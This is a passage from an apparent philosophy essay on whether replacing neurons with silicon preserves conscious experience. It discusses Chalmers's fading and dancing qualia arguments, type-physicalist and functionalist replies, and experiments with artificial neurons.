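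The objection to replacement doesn't depend on how these disputes turn out. To show that a chip can't replace a neuron, a critic needs to find something the neuron does to its neighbours that the chip can't do. The critic doesn't have to show that this effect, or anything else, is necessary for consciousness.

### Who can use this reply

A functionalist can accept everything Cao says, so rejecting the replacement premise in this way is not type-physicalism. If pain is a causal role, and only neurons can play that role under the actual laws of nature, then only creatures with neurons feel pain, and they feel it because their neurons play that role. Cao describes her reasons as functionalist and calls her view "not a brute identity theory". She adds that a functionalist and an identity theorist might agree about exactly which systems have minds but disagree about why. She also says her argument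 is compatible with the principle of organisational invariance.

Type-physicalists don't need this reply, since they can deny that a silicon brain feels pain however well its parts do the neurons' work. It would still help them, because Chalmers couldn't use a silicon isomorph as a counterexample to their view if no such isomorph were possible. But it wouldn't show that pain is a neural kind. Even if pain never occurs without a particular neural kind, a functionalist can explain this by saying that nothing else can play pain's functional role.

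Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, finds several meanings of "biological naturalism" in the literature. On one, a conscious system must be alive. On another, the laws of nature require some biological property for consciousness, which both dualists and physicalists could accept. A third contrasts biological naturalism with functionalism, and de Weerd asks whether people who use the term this way reject functionalism altogether or only want a more fine-grained version. Godfrey-Smith calls his own view biological "in part". He doesn't think that an artificial system would have to be alive to be conscious, or made of the same materials as we are, so on the strictest definition he would not be a biological naturalist.

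### What artificial neurons have done so far

No one has replaced a human neuron with a chip that does everything the neuron did, but experimenters have connected electronic devices to living nerve cells and reproduced some of what neurons do. The significance of these results depends heavily on whether a replacement must preserve a part's input-output function, the organisation of the whole brain, or all of a neuron's causal powers.

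The closest experiment to Chalmers's first step used lobster neurons. A circuit of about 14 neurons produces the regular rhythm with which part of a lobster's stomach moves. In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, Attila Szücs and colleagues (2000) built an analogue electronic neuron that fired in similar patterns and connected it to living cells from this circuit, so that each could influence the other. When they connected it to cells that had lost their normal rhythm after being cut off from the rest of the circuit, the rhythm came back.

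This shows that living neurons can work with an electronic device and that the device can restore a function of the circuit. But the experimenters had to adjust the strength and direction of the artificial connection, and the result depended on these settings. They matched the neuron's electrical behaviour but not its chemical signals or its changes over weeks. The device therefore approximated part of a neuron's input-output function. It preserved the circuit's organisation only on a coarse description, and it had few of the neuron's other causal powers.

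Other experiments have worked on a larger scale, in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*, Theodore Berger and colleagues (2011) recorded neurons in two connected parts of the hippocampus while rats did a memory task. They fitted a model that predicted the firing in one part from the firing in the other, then delivered the predicted pattern through electrodes. When drugs had blocked normal transmission between neurons, this stimulation could restore the rats' performance. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) applied a similar method to people with epilepsy in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. Stimulation based on each patient's own patterns improved short-term memory in the task by 37 per cent and recognition in a later test by 35 per cent.

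These devices come close to the idea of replacing a region with its input-output function, since the model contains nothing that corresponds to the individual cells and synapses between the two parts. In the human study, though, the patients' neurons were all still in place, and the electrodes assisted them. Neither device preserved the organisation inside the hippocampus. The researchers also didn't need an exact match, because an imperfect pattern can still improve someone's memory. Leaving everything a person is disposed to say and do unchanged is much harder.

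In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a large cortical neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed a type of receptor that makes the dendrites respond in more complicated ways, one hidden layer was enough. This is good evidence that a neuron does more than add up its inputs, and it shows that a digital system can learn the more complicated function. But the networks imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron, not a living cell, so they also lacked anything the model left out, such as nitric oxide. At best, they captured the input-output function of the cell's electrical activity.

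More recent devices have begun to match the physical scale of a neuron's signals. Shuai Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values*, made an artificial neuron using protein wires grown by bacteria. It works at about a tenth of a volt, close to the voltage of a nerve impulse, and the team added sensors so that chemicals in the surrounding fluid could alter its firing. They also connected it to living heart cells and used it to process the cells' signals. The device matches several measurements of a typical neuron, but it doesn't match a particular neuron's response to every input, so it doesn't yet satisfy even the input-output sense of preservation. Nobody has tested it inside a brain.

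These experiments weaken one possible argument against the replacement premise, that living nerve cells would not work with any artificial device, but they don't confirm the premise. The main uncertainty is how much of a neuron's function a device has to reproduce, and the experiments can't settle that because their goals were modest.

### How exact the copy has to be

In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers replied to the worry that a chip could not match a neuron exactly, and he raised the passage again when Godfrey-Smith gave his talk. In duplicating our cognitive capacities, he wrote, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Neurons are noisy, so a neuron may respond to the same input in any of a range of ways, and the brain has to work with whichever response occurs. If the chip's response is always within that range, the neuron could have responded the same way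 on the same occasion.

The brain also tolerates much bigger disturbances. People lose neurons throughout their lives without their experience of colour changing. In Parkinson's disease, a large share of the dopamine-producing cells in one part of the midbrain has usually died before anyone notices a symptom. It would be surprising if a system that keeps working after losing so many cells depended on the exact arrival time of every nitric oxide molecule.

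Godfrey-Smith replies that the comparison covers only one operation at a time. Neurons change with use, so they don't follow a fixed rule that a chip could copy once. Small departures from what the living system would have done can also compound.

A simple case shows what is right about this reply. Suppose that a neuron fires on average 10 milliseconds after it receives an input, with a typical variation of 1 millisecond, and that a chip always fires after 10.5 milliseconds. On any single occasion, the neuron might well have fired at that moment. In a chain of 100 such neurons, the random variations partly cancel out, so a signal takes about 1,000 milliseconds to get through, with a typical variation of only 10 milliseconds. A chain of 100 chips takes 1,050 milliseconds, and the neurons would almost never take that long. So chips that each stay within the normal range of the neuron they replace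 can still form a chain that falls outside the normal range of the original.

But the case also shows how to repair Chalmers's reply. The chips should vary with the same average and spread as the neurons, and if a neuron's average shifts with use, its chip's average should shift in the same way. A chain of such chips would take about 1,000 milliseconds, as the neurons did. Godfrey-Smith is right that this requires more than a response within the normal range, but it doesn't require a perfect copy of what each neuron would have done, since with noise there may be no such thing.

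Chalmers might not need even this much. Suppose that the switch slows the subject's reactions by a few milliseconds. A laboratory instrument could detect the delay, and Godfrey-Smith is right that the organisation would not be exactly the same. But such a short delay doesn't amount to the subject thinking that an apple has turned from red to blue. To escape the puzzle, a critic has to say either that the experience changes only slightly when the processing changes slightly, or that the silicon disturbs the brain enough for the subject to notice. The first answer is close to Chalmers's own view, except that it requires similar organisation rather than identical organisation. A critic who gives the second answer needs evidence that even the best possible circuit would cause a large disturbance, and the fact that no copy is exact doesn't show this.

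The brain's tolerance of noise helps Chalmers less when the replacement is large, since a brain might tolerate a thousand crude chips but fail with a billion. It copes with the loss of scattered cells partly because other living cells adjust. Cao notes that living neurons regulate their own activity, with help from glia. If silicon replaced a whole region, it would have to make these adjustments too.

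A defender of replacement can also reply, as Pylyshyn did, that if a detail matters, the chip's specification should include its effect. No single example from biology can defeat this reply, because once a critic identifies an effect, an engineer can try to include it. Campero and colleagues make a related point that someone who rejects the Neuron Doctrine might conclude that digital systems can't be conscious, or might conclude only that they would need to run a more complicated algorithm to be conscious.

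Each effect added to the replacement part requires more sensors, computation and energy, and leaves fewer materials that could do everything at once. At some point the defender of replacement is proposing to add an effect that nobody has shown how to add. Neither side can settle the matter by extending its list, because the defender needs an actual design that fits the space, speed and energy available, and the critic needs a reason why every such design would fail. Cao gives good grounds for pessimism about digital silicon, but she presents the matter as an empirical bet.

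Silicon parts need not be digital. Analogue circuits vary continuously, as neurons do, and some neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on nervous systems, communicate with spikes. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner thinks engineers could soon build many if not all of the properties Seth discusses into artificial systems, including continuous processes and fine-grained timing. He finds it hard to think of any functional property of living things that a synthetic system couldn't have in principle. Godfrey-Smith agrees that someone might build an artificial system with large-scale patterns like those in brains, though not by running a program on an ordinary computer. Schwitzgebel (2026) and his co-author Jeremy Pober argue that consciousness can arise in various materials, but they disagree about whether this extends to anything as different from a brain as a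 computer chip.

Chalmers would accept any replacement material that does not belong to the relevant neural kind. But the more a material has to resemble living tissue to work, the less obvious it is that it falls outside that kind. A synthetic cell might release nitric oxide and ATP, produce waves like those of a neuron and rewire itself with use, but have a membrane that no organism makes. A type-physicalist who defines the neural kind by such processes could say that the synthetic cell belongs to it, and that a brain built from these cells would therefore feel pain. Someone who insists on natural membranes would have to explain why the membrane matters to pain when it changes nothing that the cell does.

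## The reply that the organisation stays but the physical type changes

Suppose engineers replace a small region of someone's visual cortex with a silicon circuit that does everything the region did for the rest of the brain, including matching the timing of its signals and its release of nitric oxide, and the circuit works for years. Anyone who had rejected the replacement premise on empirical grounds would have to withdraw the objection. A type-physicalist would not, because type-physicalism identifies the experience of red with the neural activity itself rather than with its function, and the replacement has removed that activity.

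### Same role, different kind

Type-physicalists reason that if seeing red is a neural kind N, and activity in a silicon circuit doesn't belong to N, then that activity isn't an experience of red, however exactly the circuit does what the neurons did. Similarly, if potassium chloride replaced the table salt in a soup and nobody could taste the difference, it still wouldn't be sodium chloride. This reasoning suits the version of type-physicalism that Hill and Polger hold. It suits the Lewis and Armstrong version less well, because there a state's role partly determines whether it counts as pain.

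Hill defended type-physicalism in his 1991 book *Sensations*, and McLaughlin has defended it in later papers. Both argue that experiences of a certain kind go together with brain states of a certain kind, and that the simplest explanation is that they are the same thing. This is a good argument against a dualist, who needs extra laws to connect the two. It is weaker against a functionalist, because in ordinary human beings the neural state and the role it plays occur together, so any evidence that links experience with one also links it with the other. Chalmers's switch would separate the state from the role, but the subject would give the same reports whichever view was true.

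If seeing red is N, Chalmers's conclusion is false, so at least one of his six premises is false too, but the identity doesn't settle which. A type-physicalist who has granted a perfect isomorph has two main candidates left. One is the noticing premise, and rejecting it means accepting that an attentive person could miss a large change in their own experience. The other is premise 3, that somewhere in the series two systems differ in at most a tenth of their parts but differ noticeably in experience. Whether a type-physicalist can reject premise 3 depends on what sort of physical kind an experience is.

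### Block on mechanisms below the level of computation

Block, who invented the example of the people of China interacting like neurons, suggests looking for the relevant kind among the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (online 2025, print 2026) distinguishes these mechanisms from the computations themselves. As Block explained to the physicist Sean Carroll in a January 2026 interview, electronics, relays or gears can all add two numbers, and we regard them as doing the same computation in different ways. Computational functionalists think that certain computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Block thinks consciousness may also require a particular kind of mechanism.

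One of his examples is that a machine can carry out all the computations that describe a liquid freezing into a crystalline solid without anything in the machine freezing. Reasoning seems different, because a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block doesn't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. He told Carroll that we have to extrapolate from ourselves when we ask whether an unfamiliar being is conscious, and that we have no reason to extrapolate from our computations rather than from the mechanisms below them. He put the probability of each view at 50 per cent.

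A silicon circuit in a living brain has to compute and also affect its neighbours as the original neurons did. The freezing example can be adapted to include such effects. Water that freezes in a pipe expands and may burst it. A mechanical device in the pipe could expand at the same moment and burst it in the same way, without any ice. A type-physicalist can say that the silicon circuit likewise has the effects of an experience of red without being one.

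Block's candidate for the mechanism is the mixture of electrical and chemical signalling in nervous systems like ours, where signals are electrical within a neuron and usually chemical between neurons. He mentioned comb jellies, simple sea animals whose nervous system is almost entirely electrical in at least one stage of life. More complex animals evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems rather than from the comb jelly lineage. He called the connection with consciousness speculative and said the evidence about which animals evolved first was still changing.

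Even if the biology holds up, it is hard to use in support of type-physicalism. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, Block considers whether chemical signalling matters because it helps neurons inhibit one another or because it makes learning possible. But a perfect isomorph of the nervous system would also inhibit and learn, so a type-physicalist who grants the isomorph can't appeal to either function. The type-physicalist needs the chemistry to contribute something that makes no difference to what the animal can do, and the success of a lineage is not evidence of that.

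SelfAwarePatterns also objects that every realiser plays some lower-level causal role, so the dispute is about which layer of functions matters. According to the post, Block answers that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless the universe is made of information. This may be right, but a non-computational process can still consist entirely in how its parts affect one another. Block told Carroll that mechanisms matter and the material doesn't. He said neurons might work with different ions, and perhaps there is even "some silicon way of doing it".

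His view therefore supports type-physicalism less than it first appears to. A functionalist could treat a Block-style mechanism as functional organisation at a finer grain, in which case a silicon circuit that reproduced the mechanism would preserve the experience. A type-physicalist could treat the same mechanism as a broad physical kind. They could disagree only about a system that shared every causal relation in the mechanism but belonged to a different kind.

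In a keynote abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), the speaker argues against Block's way of dividing the debate and says that in living, conscious beings roles and realisers are "inextricably related". If that is true, no other material could take over the role, which is the earlier objection to the replacement premise. A type-physicalist could welcome this, but it would remove the case on which type-physicalism and functionalism disagree.

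### Functional equivalents that differ in consciousness

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two views that people often conflate. On what we can call the capacity view, computers of familiar designs could never acquire some broad ability that consciousness requires. By a broad ability he means something visible from outside or a coarse feature of how a mind works, such as long-term memory or detecting an object's edges in camera images. On the material view, a computer might have every such ability and still not be conscious, because consciousness also requires some fine-grained process that the computer lacks. He thinks Searle may hold the material view and Godfrey-Smith the capacity view, and that Block explores both.

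A defender of the capacity view has to name an ability, argue that consciousness requires it, and argue that computers couldn't have it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can do all three. If frogs are conscious, for example, the defender has to say that no ordinary computer could ever match what a frog can do.

A type-physicalist who accepts that the isomorph is possible holds an extreme version of the material view. Two systems can share all their broad abilities and still be organised very differently at the level of neurons. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires many processes running in parallel could therefore hold the material view and still be a functionalist. The type-physicalist says that experience could differ even if the two systems' organisation matched neuron by neuron.

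One of the two difficulties Schwitzgebel raises for the material view is his argument from aliens. He argues that humans are unlikely to be the only conscious species in the universe, and that the others have probably evolved in a variety of materials. Once we allow consciousness in some of those materials, he says, anyone who excludes computer chips has to explain why that difference in material matters when others don't.

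A type-physicalist can answer that each alien experience is identical with a physical kind found in alien bodies. This works for seeing red and for pain, but being conscious is also a mental property. On Stoljar's formulation, every mental property that anything actually has is identical with some physical property, so humans and conscious aliens must share a physical property that makes them both conscious. If the aliens have no neurons, that property can't involve neurons. The type-physicalist must find a very broad physical kind that covers both, restrict the theory to specific experiences and explain consciousness in general differently, or deny that the aliens are conscious.

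The other difficulty concerns what consciousness is for. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine two systems, one conscious and one not, that both learn flexibly, talk about themselves, cooperate with others and give up small gains for complicated long-term plans. Consciousness would then not be needed for any of the psychological abilities we normally associate with it, which he finds possible but unnatural. If a defender of the material view replies that the process missing from the unconscious system contributes to one of these abilities, the material view becomes the capacity view.

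The type-physicalist has a better reply to this than to the point about aliens. Sodium chloride makes most soups salty, even though potassium chloride could have made them taste the same. Likewise, if pain is a neural kind, it does make people cry out and nurse their injuries, even if something else could have had the same effects in a silicon body. So experience has effects on this view. But the type-physicalist does have to accept that natural selection favoured our ancestors' brains for what they did, and that those brains had experiences because they happened to be made of cells.

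### How much change a neural kind can survive

The material of a brain changes all the time, even without a surgeon. Cells break down their proteins and build new ones, and most of the proteins in a mammal's brain last for days or weeks. Suppose a neuron replaces half of its proteins every ten days. After two months, its original stock has halved six times, and less than 2 per cent of it remains. The other molecules and atoms in the cell also move around constantly.

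This is why Chalmers warned that if experience depended on the material, our own qualia might be dancing all the time. He thinks the level of function is the only principled place to draw a line between changes that affect experience and changes that don't.

A river remains water although different molecules flow past every second, and water poured from a jug into a bowl is still water although its shape changes. Both are water because they consist of H2O. Similarly, when a neuron replaces a worn-out protein, it normally builds another of the same type. This turnover exchanges one token molecule for another, while replacing the neuron with a silicon circuit removes those types of molecule altogether. Because type-physicalists identify experiences with physical types, they have a principled reason to treat the two kinds of replacement differently.

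Some natural changes are harder to dismiss. Over a year, a neuron might replace one type of sodium channel, a protein that lets sodium ions through its membrane, with another type that has a slightly different structure. It might also adjust the number of channels so that it fires exactly as before. If the neural kind requires the original channel, the person's experience would change during the year without anyone noticing, but if the kind allows either channel, the experience would stay the same.

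Most type-physicalists would presumably choose the broader kind, but they need a reason. If they have given up the noticing premise to deal with the switch, they can't say that the person would have noticed a change. Their best reason would be that neuroscientists already group the two channels together, because both let the same ions through a membrane in response to voltage. This reason is good but limited, because scientific kinds don't always have obvious boundaries. For example, heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Chemists call it a form of water, but it freezes at nearly 4 °C and can poison animals that drink enough of it.

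A neural kind thus has to be broad enough to cover the variation within one person's brain over a lifetime, and probably the differences between people too, unless no two people have ever shared a kind of pain. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that such breadth is normal in neuroscience, where researchers identify corresponding areas in the brains of different species. In their view, philosophers had made it look easy for one mental state to have many realisers by describing the mental state coarsely and the brain state finely. If we describe a human and an octopus simply as "in pain", we should compare their brains just as coarsely.

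Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), add that two things made of different materials are different realisers only if the difference affects how they do the job. Shapiro's example is a pair of corkscrews of the same design, one made of steel and the other of aluminium. Both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork, and both corkscrews pull it in the same way. A corkscrew with a different mechanism would count as a different realiser.

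Whether silicon is like aluminium in this respect depends on the circuit. A digital chip that calculates a neuron's response and sends out the answer seems to work differently from a neuron. An analogue circuit whose voltages rise and fall as they do across a membrane works more like one. If neuroscience ended up with a kind broad enough to include both neurons and the analogue circuit, seeing red could be a physical kind, and the person with that circuit could still see red after the switch flipped. Type-physicalists and functionalists would then not disagree about that case. This resembles a position that *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* attributes to Seth under the name "substrate flexibility", which falls between the view that consciousness is independent of its material and the view that it isn't.

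But Chalmers doesn't need that particular circuit. He can repeat the argument with digital chips, or with homunculi who send each other messages, as long as the new parts keep the organisation. To avoid the conflict completely, the type-physicalist would need a kind that included every material in which the organisation could exist. The organisation is the only relevant thing those systems are sure to share, so identifying experience with a kind that broad would be accepting functionalism, even if the view were still called the identity theory.

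So the type-physicalist has to draw the boundary somewhere between two sorts of sodium channel and a crowd of homunculi. These cases are very different, and a boundary between them need not be arbitrary. It may still be vague, and the series from an ordinary brain to a silicon one crosses it.

### A bronze statue that turns to gold

Mogensen bases his answer to the Fading Qualia argument on that vagueness. He argues that it gradually becomes unclear whether the pattern of activity in Joe's head is still brain activity. On the biological view he describes, the tissue is as essential to an experience as the pattern. He compares this with water, which is the liquid form of H2O and not of any other clear, drinkable substance.

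His analogy is a bronze statue of Aristotle on a pedestal at the Lyceum. Aristotle's admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, keeping the statue's shape exactly the same, until no bronze is left. At some point, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal. But throughout the process, there is definitely no bronze of anyone else there.

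In the analogy, the statue's shape corresponds to the pattern of activity and its bronze to the neural tissue. A bronze of someone else would correspond to a different experience. The half-gold statue is not a bronze of another philosopher, so by analogy Joe, halfway along the series, does not have a pale pink experience. Either he has the original vivid experience or he has none, and it is indeterminate which.

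Joe will still say, mistakenly, that he is definitely conscious, but Mogensen doesn't find this mistake troubling. Anyone who denies the principle of organisational invariance already accepts that Robot, at the end of the series, says the same thing and is wrong. Chalmers's claim that conscious beings generally judge their experiences correctly is a generalisation from known cases, which include no uncontroversial case of borderline consciousness.

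Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that there could be a borderline case of consciousness. A pain may be faint, but it seems that either something hurts or nothing does. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to human beings by small steps, and a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one seems incredible. He also thinks that insisting on a sharp line comes close to begging the question. "Brain activity" is obviously vague, so someone who takes consciousness to be a form of brain activity has every reason to expect borderline cases.

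That seems fair, but it has an uncomfortable consequence. If a patient whose brain is half silicon appears to be in agony, there may be no fact about whether the patient is suffering. We could choose some proportion of neurons as the cut-off, but that wouldn't tell us anything new about the patient. The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* makes a similar point about a rival theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content widely. Specifying how closely another creature's broadcasting network has to resemble a human one would be "a stipulation, not a discovery". The post treats this as harmless because, on that theory, there are no qualia and nothing extra appears in the world when consciousness does. A type-physicalist agrees that nothing extra appears but accepts that felt qualities are real, which makes it more uncomfortable to say that whether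 someone is in pain depends partly on where we draw a line.

### A sentence in fading pencil

Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap. There would also be one neuron whose replacement ended the brain activity, and with it the whole vivid experience. Chalmers thinks such a sudden loss would be absurd, so Mogensen offers a second analogy to make it seem less absurd.

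If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing less hard with the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter until the page is blank. But as long as there is a sentence at all, it describes the socks as bright yellow. The marks that carry the content can gradually get worse while the content stays exactly the same and then disappears all at once.

Experiences have content too, since they represent the world as being a certain way. The brain activity that carries the content might deteriorate as silicon replaces neurons, while the player's uniform keeps looking bright red until there is no experience left. Mogensen adds that we mostly find out about our experiences by attending to what they represent. If we try to examine the blueness of our experience of the sky, we end up looking at the sky. So if Joe's experience has deteriorated only in the way faint writing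 does, it isn't surprising that he doesn't notice.

The analogy is more convincing for colours than for headaches. An experience of a red uniform naturally seems to represent something outside the person. It is less clear what a throbbing headache represents, or whether its intensity belongs only to what it represents. If some of the intensity belongs to the experience itself, it could fade while Joe goes on complaining, which Chalmers found very hard to believe.

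### A sudden loss from gradual laws

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss without relying on vagueness. Chalmers had argued that sudden loss would require a break in the laws of nature. They reply that a system governed by a continuous law can still change abruptly in the respect that matters, which is usually where the system settles rather than what it does at each instant.

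Mogensen gives their example. Let H measure how vivid a person's experience is, and let L correspond to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Vividness changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness stays constant where the right-hand side is zero, which happens when H = 0 or when L + H² − H⁴ = 0. Starting from a vivid experience, we can lower L a little at a time and solve for the value at which vividness settles.

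| L | Vividness settles at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

Below −0.25, the second equation has no solution, so vividness can only settle at zero. A tiny reduction in the number of neurons has removed the experience, even though the equation is continuous throughout. In this example, no one has a stable experience with a vividness between 0 and 0.71, whereas Chalmers had claimed that continuous laws would produce intermediate cases.

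Mogensen isn't persuaded, because Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows an equation of this kind. H also still passes through every value as it falls from 0.71 to 0. The equation doesn't specify how long the fall takes, because its unit of time could be a millisecond or a month. If the fall takes a few milliseconds, there is hardly time for anyone to be wrong about it, but if it takes an hour, the person spends that hour in Joe's position.

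The example has two more problems. First, vividness has already dropped by nearly 30 per cent between L = 0 and the cliff, so the example still includes some fading. Since the person's organisation is unchanged, they won't have reported this either. Second, the loss is hard to reverse. If a surgeon restored enough neurons to bring L back to −0.20, vividness would remain at 0, because 0 is also a stable value at that L. It could recover only once L rose above 0. Two people might then have the same organisation and number of neurons, but one would have vivid experiences and the other none, purely because of their different histories. A type-physicalist would have to find some further physical difference between them.

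### What holism does to the switch

The statue analogy depends on an assumption Mogensen calls neural holism. On this view, neurons that encode a sound or a pain produce an experience only as part of an overall pattern that brings together information from the whole brain. Otherwise, surgeons could start by replacing the neurons that handle vision, and Joe would lose his visual experience without noticing.

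One might object that injuries to the visual cortex make people blind without affecting their hearing. Mogensen replies that in these people the overall pattern is still brain activity but contains no visual information. In Joe, the pattern contains visual information supplied by silicon, and it is uncertain whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity.

Mogensen derives neural holism from the view that each part of what we experience at a given moment is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. This view is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it with some qualifications, so he can't easily object. Some who reject it do so because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity need not be available to the rest of the brain, so they have reason to doubt that people can always report what they experience. Mogensen concludes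 that Chalmers's argument faces a problem either way, though he allows that someone might reject holism for other reasons. Block holds the local view, and he questions the reliability of introspection instead.

Mogensen concentrates on Fading Qualia, but holism also affects premise 3 of the Dancing Qualia argument. The premise is most convincing when colour experience depends on one small circuit, because a single replacement could then change it from red to blue. A holist would say that switching back and forth between the neural circuit and its silicon replacement doesn't change the experience at all. If 1 per cent of the brain is silicon, the overall pattern is still definitely brain activity, so the person still has the whole of the original experience, including red.

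The holist now says that every cell in the colour area could be silicon and the person would still see red, provided that enough of the rest of the brain was neural. Whether someone saw red could then depend on what their auditory cortex was made of. A type-physicalist who was drawn to the theory by the thought that particular neurons are responsible for particular feelings would have to give up most of that thought to accept holism.

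Chalmers can also consider the point in the series where the material starts to make a difference. Suppose that a brain with up to 30 per cent silicon definitely counts as a brain and one with more than 70 per cent definitely doesn't. A switch that exchanges a tenth of the parts then can't take the subject from definitely having the original experience to definitely lacking it. Even exchanging a quarter, the most that Chalmers thinks personal identity might allow, would not be enough. If the borderline region were much narrower, a single switch could cross it, and the experience would disappear. But no conscious subject would then be left to make a mistake about it, so the noticing premise would not be violated.

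If the silicon system has a blue experience instead of none, the subject is conscious throughout the series. A surgeon could flip five switches in turn, each for a tenth of the brain, and raise the silicon share of the brain from 30 to 80 per cent within a few seconds. Someone looking at an apple would go from definitely seeing red to definitely seeing blue and would judge that nothing had happened. Vagueness about the stages in between doesn't make this easier to accept. The holist could say that the person at the end isn't the one who started, since so much of the brain has changed, but that is harder to say when the changes come one after another than all at once.

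Holism therefore protects type-physicalists from the switch only if a silicon isomorph has no experience at all. This claim fits badly with their reply to Schwitzgebel that creatures made of other materials may have experiences of their own. If silicon creatures on another planet can have experiences, it is hard to see why a silicon copy of a human brain couldn't.

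## Whether the subject would notice the switch

Suppose a type-physicalist accepts that a silicon circuit could do everything a patch of visual cortex does, and that connecting it would suddenly change someone's experience of red. The person still talks about a red apple as before. The type-physicalist must then deny at least one of three claims: that one subject has both experiences, that this subject forms no new judgement, and that a rational and attentive subject can notice so large a change.

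### Whether a new judgement could arise

Premise 5, that the subject forms no new judgement, follows if a judgement is a functional state. But someone who identifies experiences with physical kinds may want to identify judgements with physical kinds too, and a critic can charge Chalmers with begging the question, because he assumes that cognition is functional while he still has to prove that experience is linked to function. Someone who thinks that seeing red is part of judging that one sees red will reject this division, and so has no reason to agree that the judgement stays the same when the experience changes.

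The charge is fair if the premise rests only on a functional account of judgement. But Chalmers also argues that there is "no room" for a new thought when the rest of the brain carries on as before, and a type-physicalist about belief should find this convincing. Suppose that thinking "the apple has just changed colour" is a kind of neural activity, C, somewhere in the frontal lobes. Without the flip, C would not have occurred, because the subject was just looking at a red apple. Every neuron in the frontal lobes behaves as it would have without the flip, so C doesn't occur after the flip either.

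The type-physicalist could reply that C lies partly in the circuit that the surgeons replaced, but then the flip could only remove neural activity that C requires. To explain a new judgement, the type-physicalist would have to suppose something that type-physicalism does not predict: that a silicon device built to copy colour processing also happens to produce, together with the surrounding neurons, the thought that something has gone wrong.

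Searle's patient knows that he is going blind but can't say so. If such a patient were possible, he would be very useful to a type-physicalist, because a subject like him would notice the switch but be unable to report it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle adds that the patient is amazed to find himself losing control of what he says. In an ordinary person, amazement involves activity in particular parts of the brain, which also makes the heart beat faster. None of this happens in the patient, because his remaining neurons are behaving as they would in someone calm. If amazement is a neural kind, as a type-physicalist would normally say, he isn't amazed.

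Chalmers grants that it might just seem plausible for a change of material to turn a few experiences from red to blue. He finds it much less plausible that the same change could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into the thought that one is stuck in a horror film. If it could, the rules connecting brain states with thoughts would be arbitrary, because the same organisation would produce pleasure in neurons and despair in silicon.

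A type-physicalist might make the weaker claim that the flip removes a judgement without adding one. If judging that one sees red requires activity in the replaced circuit, then the subject no longer makes that judgement and so isn't mistaken. But the subject still says "I see red", still uses this as a reason to choose a matching paint, and remembers having chosen it for that reason. The type-physicalist would have to explain how this reasoning can go on without the judgement on which it seems to depend.

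### Thoughts that contain the experience they are about

The content of a thought can change even if the neurons that carry it do not. Someone who looks at a cup and thinks "this cup is chipped" is thinking about a different cup if a friend has secretly swapped it for another just like it. A thought about one's own experience might change in a similar way when the switch flips.

Block gives an account of such thoughts in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*. He uses "phenomenal concept" to mean, roughly, a mental representation that a person uses to think about an experience in terms of how it feels. In the simplest version of his account, the feeling represents itself in thought. When someone thinks that the pleasure they are having now is the best ever, the pleasure itself takes the place of a word in a sentence. When they later think that it was the best ever, a faint image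 of the pleasure takes that place instead. Similarly, a customer might order more cloth by writing "like this" and pinning a scrap to the letter.

Block devised this account to answer Max Black's objection to Smart, not to deal with the switch. The objection concerns the felt property by which we seem to pick out an experience. On Block's account, we pick out the experience by means of the experience itself, so there is no further property to explain. A type-physicalist therefore has a reason, independent of the silicon replacement, to accept the account.

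Block notes that if two people's colour experiences are inverted relative to each other, their concepts of red may work in the same way but contain different feelings. The switch would create the same difference between one person's concepts before and after the flip. The table applies his account to three thoughts the subject might have while looking at the apple, assuming the flip changes the experience from red to blue.

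| The subject thinks | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| "I am having this experience" | true, and contains red | true, and contains blue |
| "This is how the apple looked a moment ago" | true | false |
| "This is how ripe tomatoes usually look to me" | true | false |

After the flip, the subject's judgement has a new content, though it plays the same role as the old one. Chalmers can accept this, because his argument needs only that the subject doesn't judge that the experience has changed. But the subject now seems less strange than Joe in the Fading Qualia argument, who is wrong about what he is experiencing even as he describes it. The subject is right about the present experience, considered by itself, and wrong only when comparing it with other experiences.

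This is of limited help to a type-physicalist, because it works only if the silicon produces some experience for the thought to contain. If the colour goes missing, as type-physicalism more naturally predicts, the thought "I am having this experience" lacks the colour it should contain, and there is nothing for it to be right about. Many everyday judgements are also implicit comparisons. Calling an experience red normally means that it is like the ones that tomatoes and fire engines produce, and this is false after the flip. Even if every judgement about the present is true, a person who watches the apple through ten flips will wrongly conclude ten times that it looks the same as before.

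### One person or two

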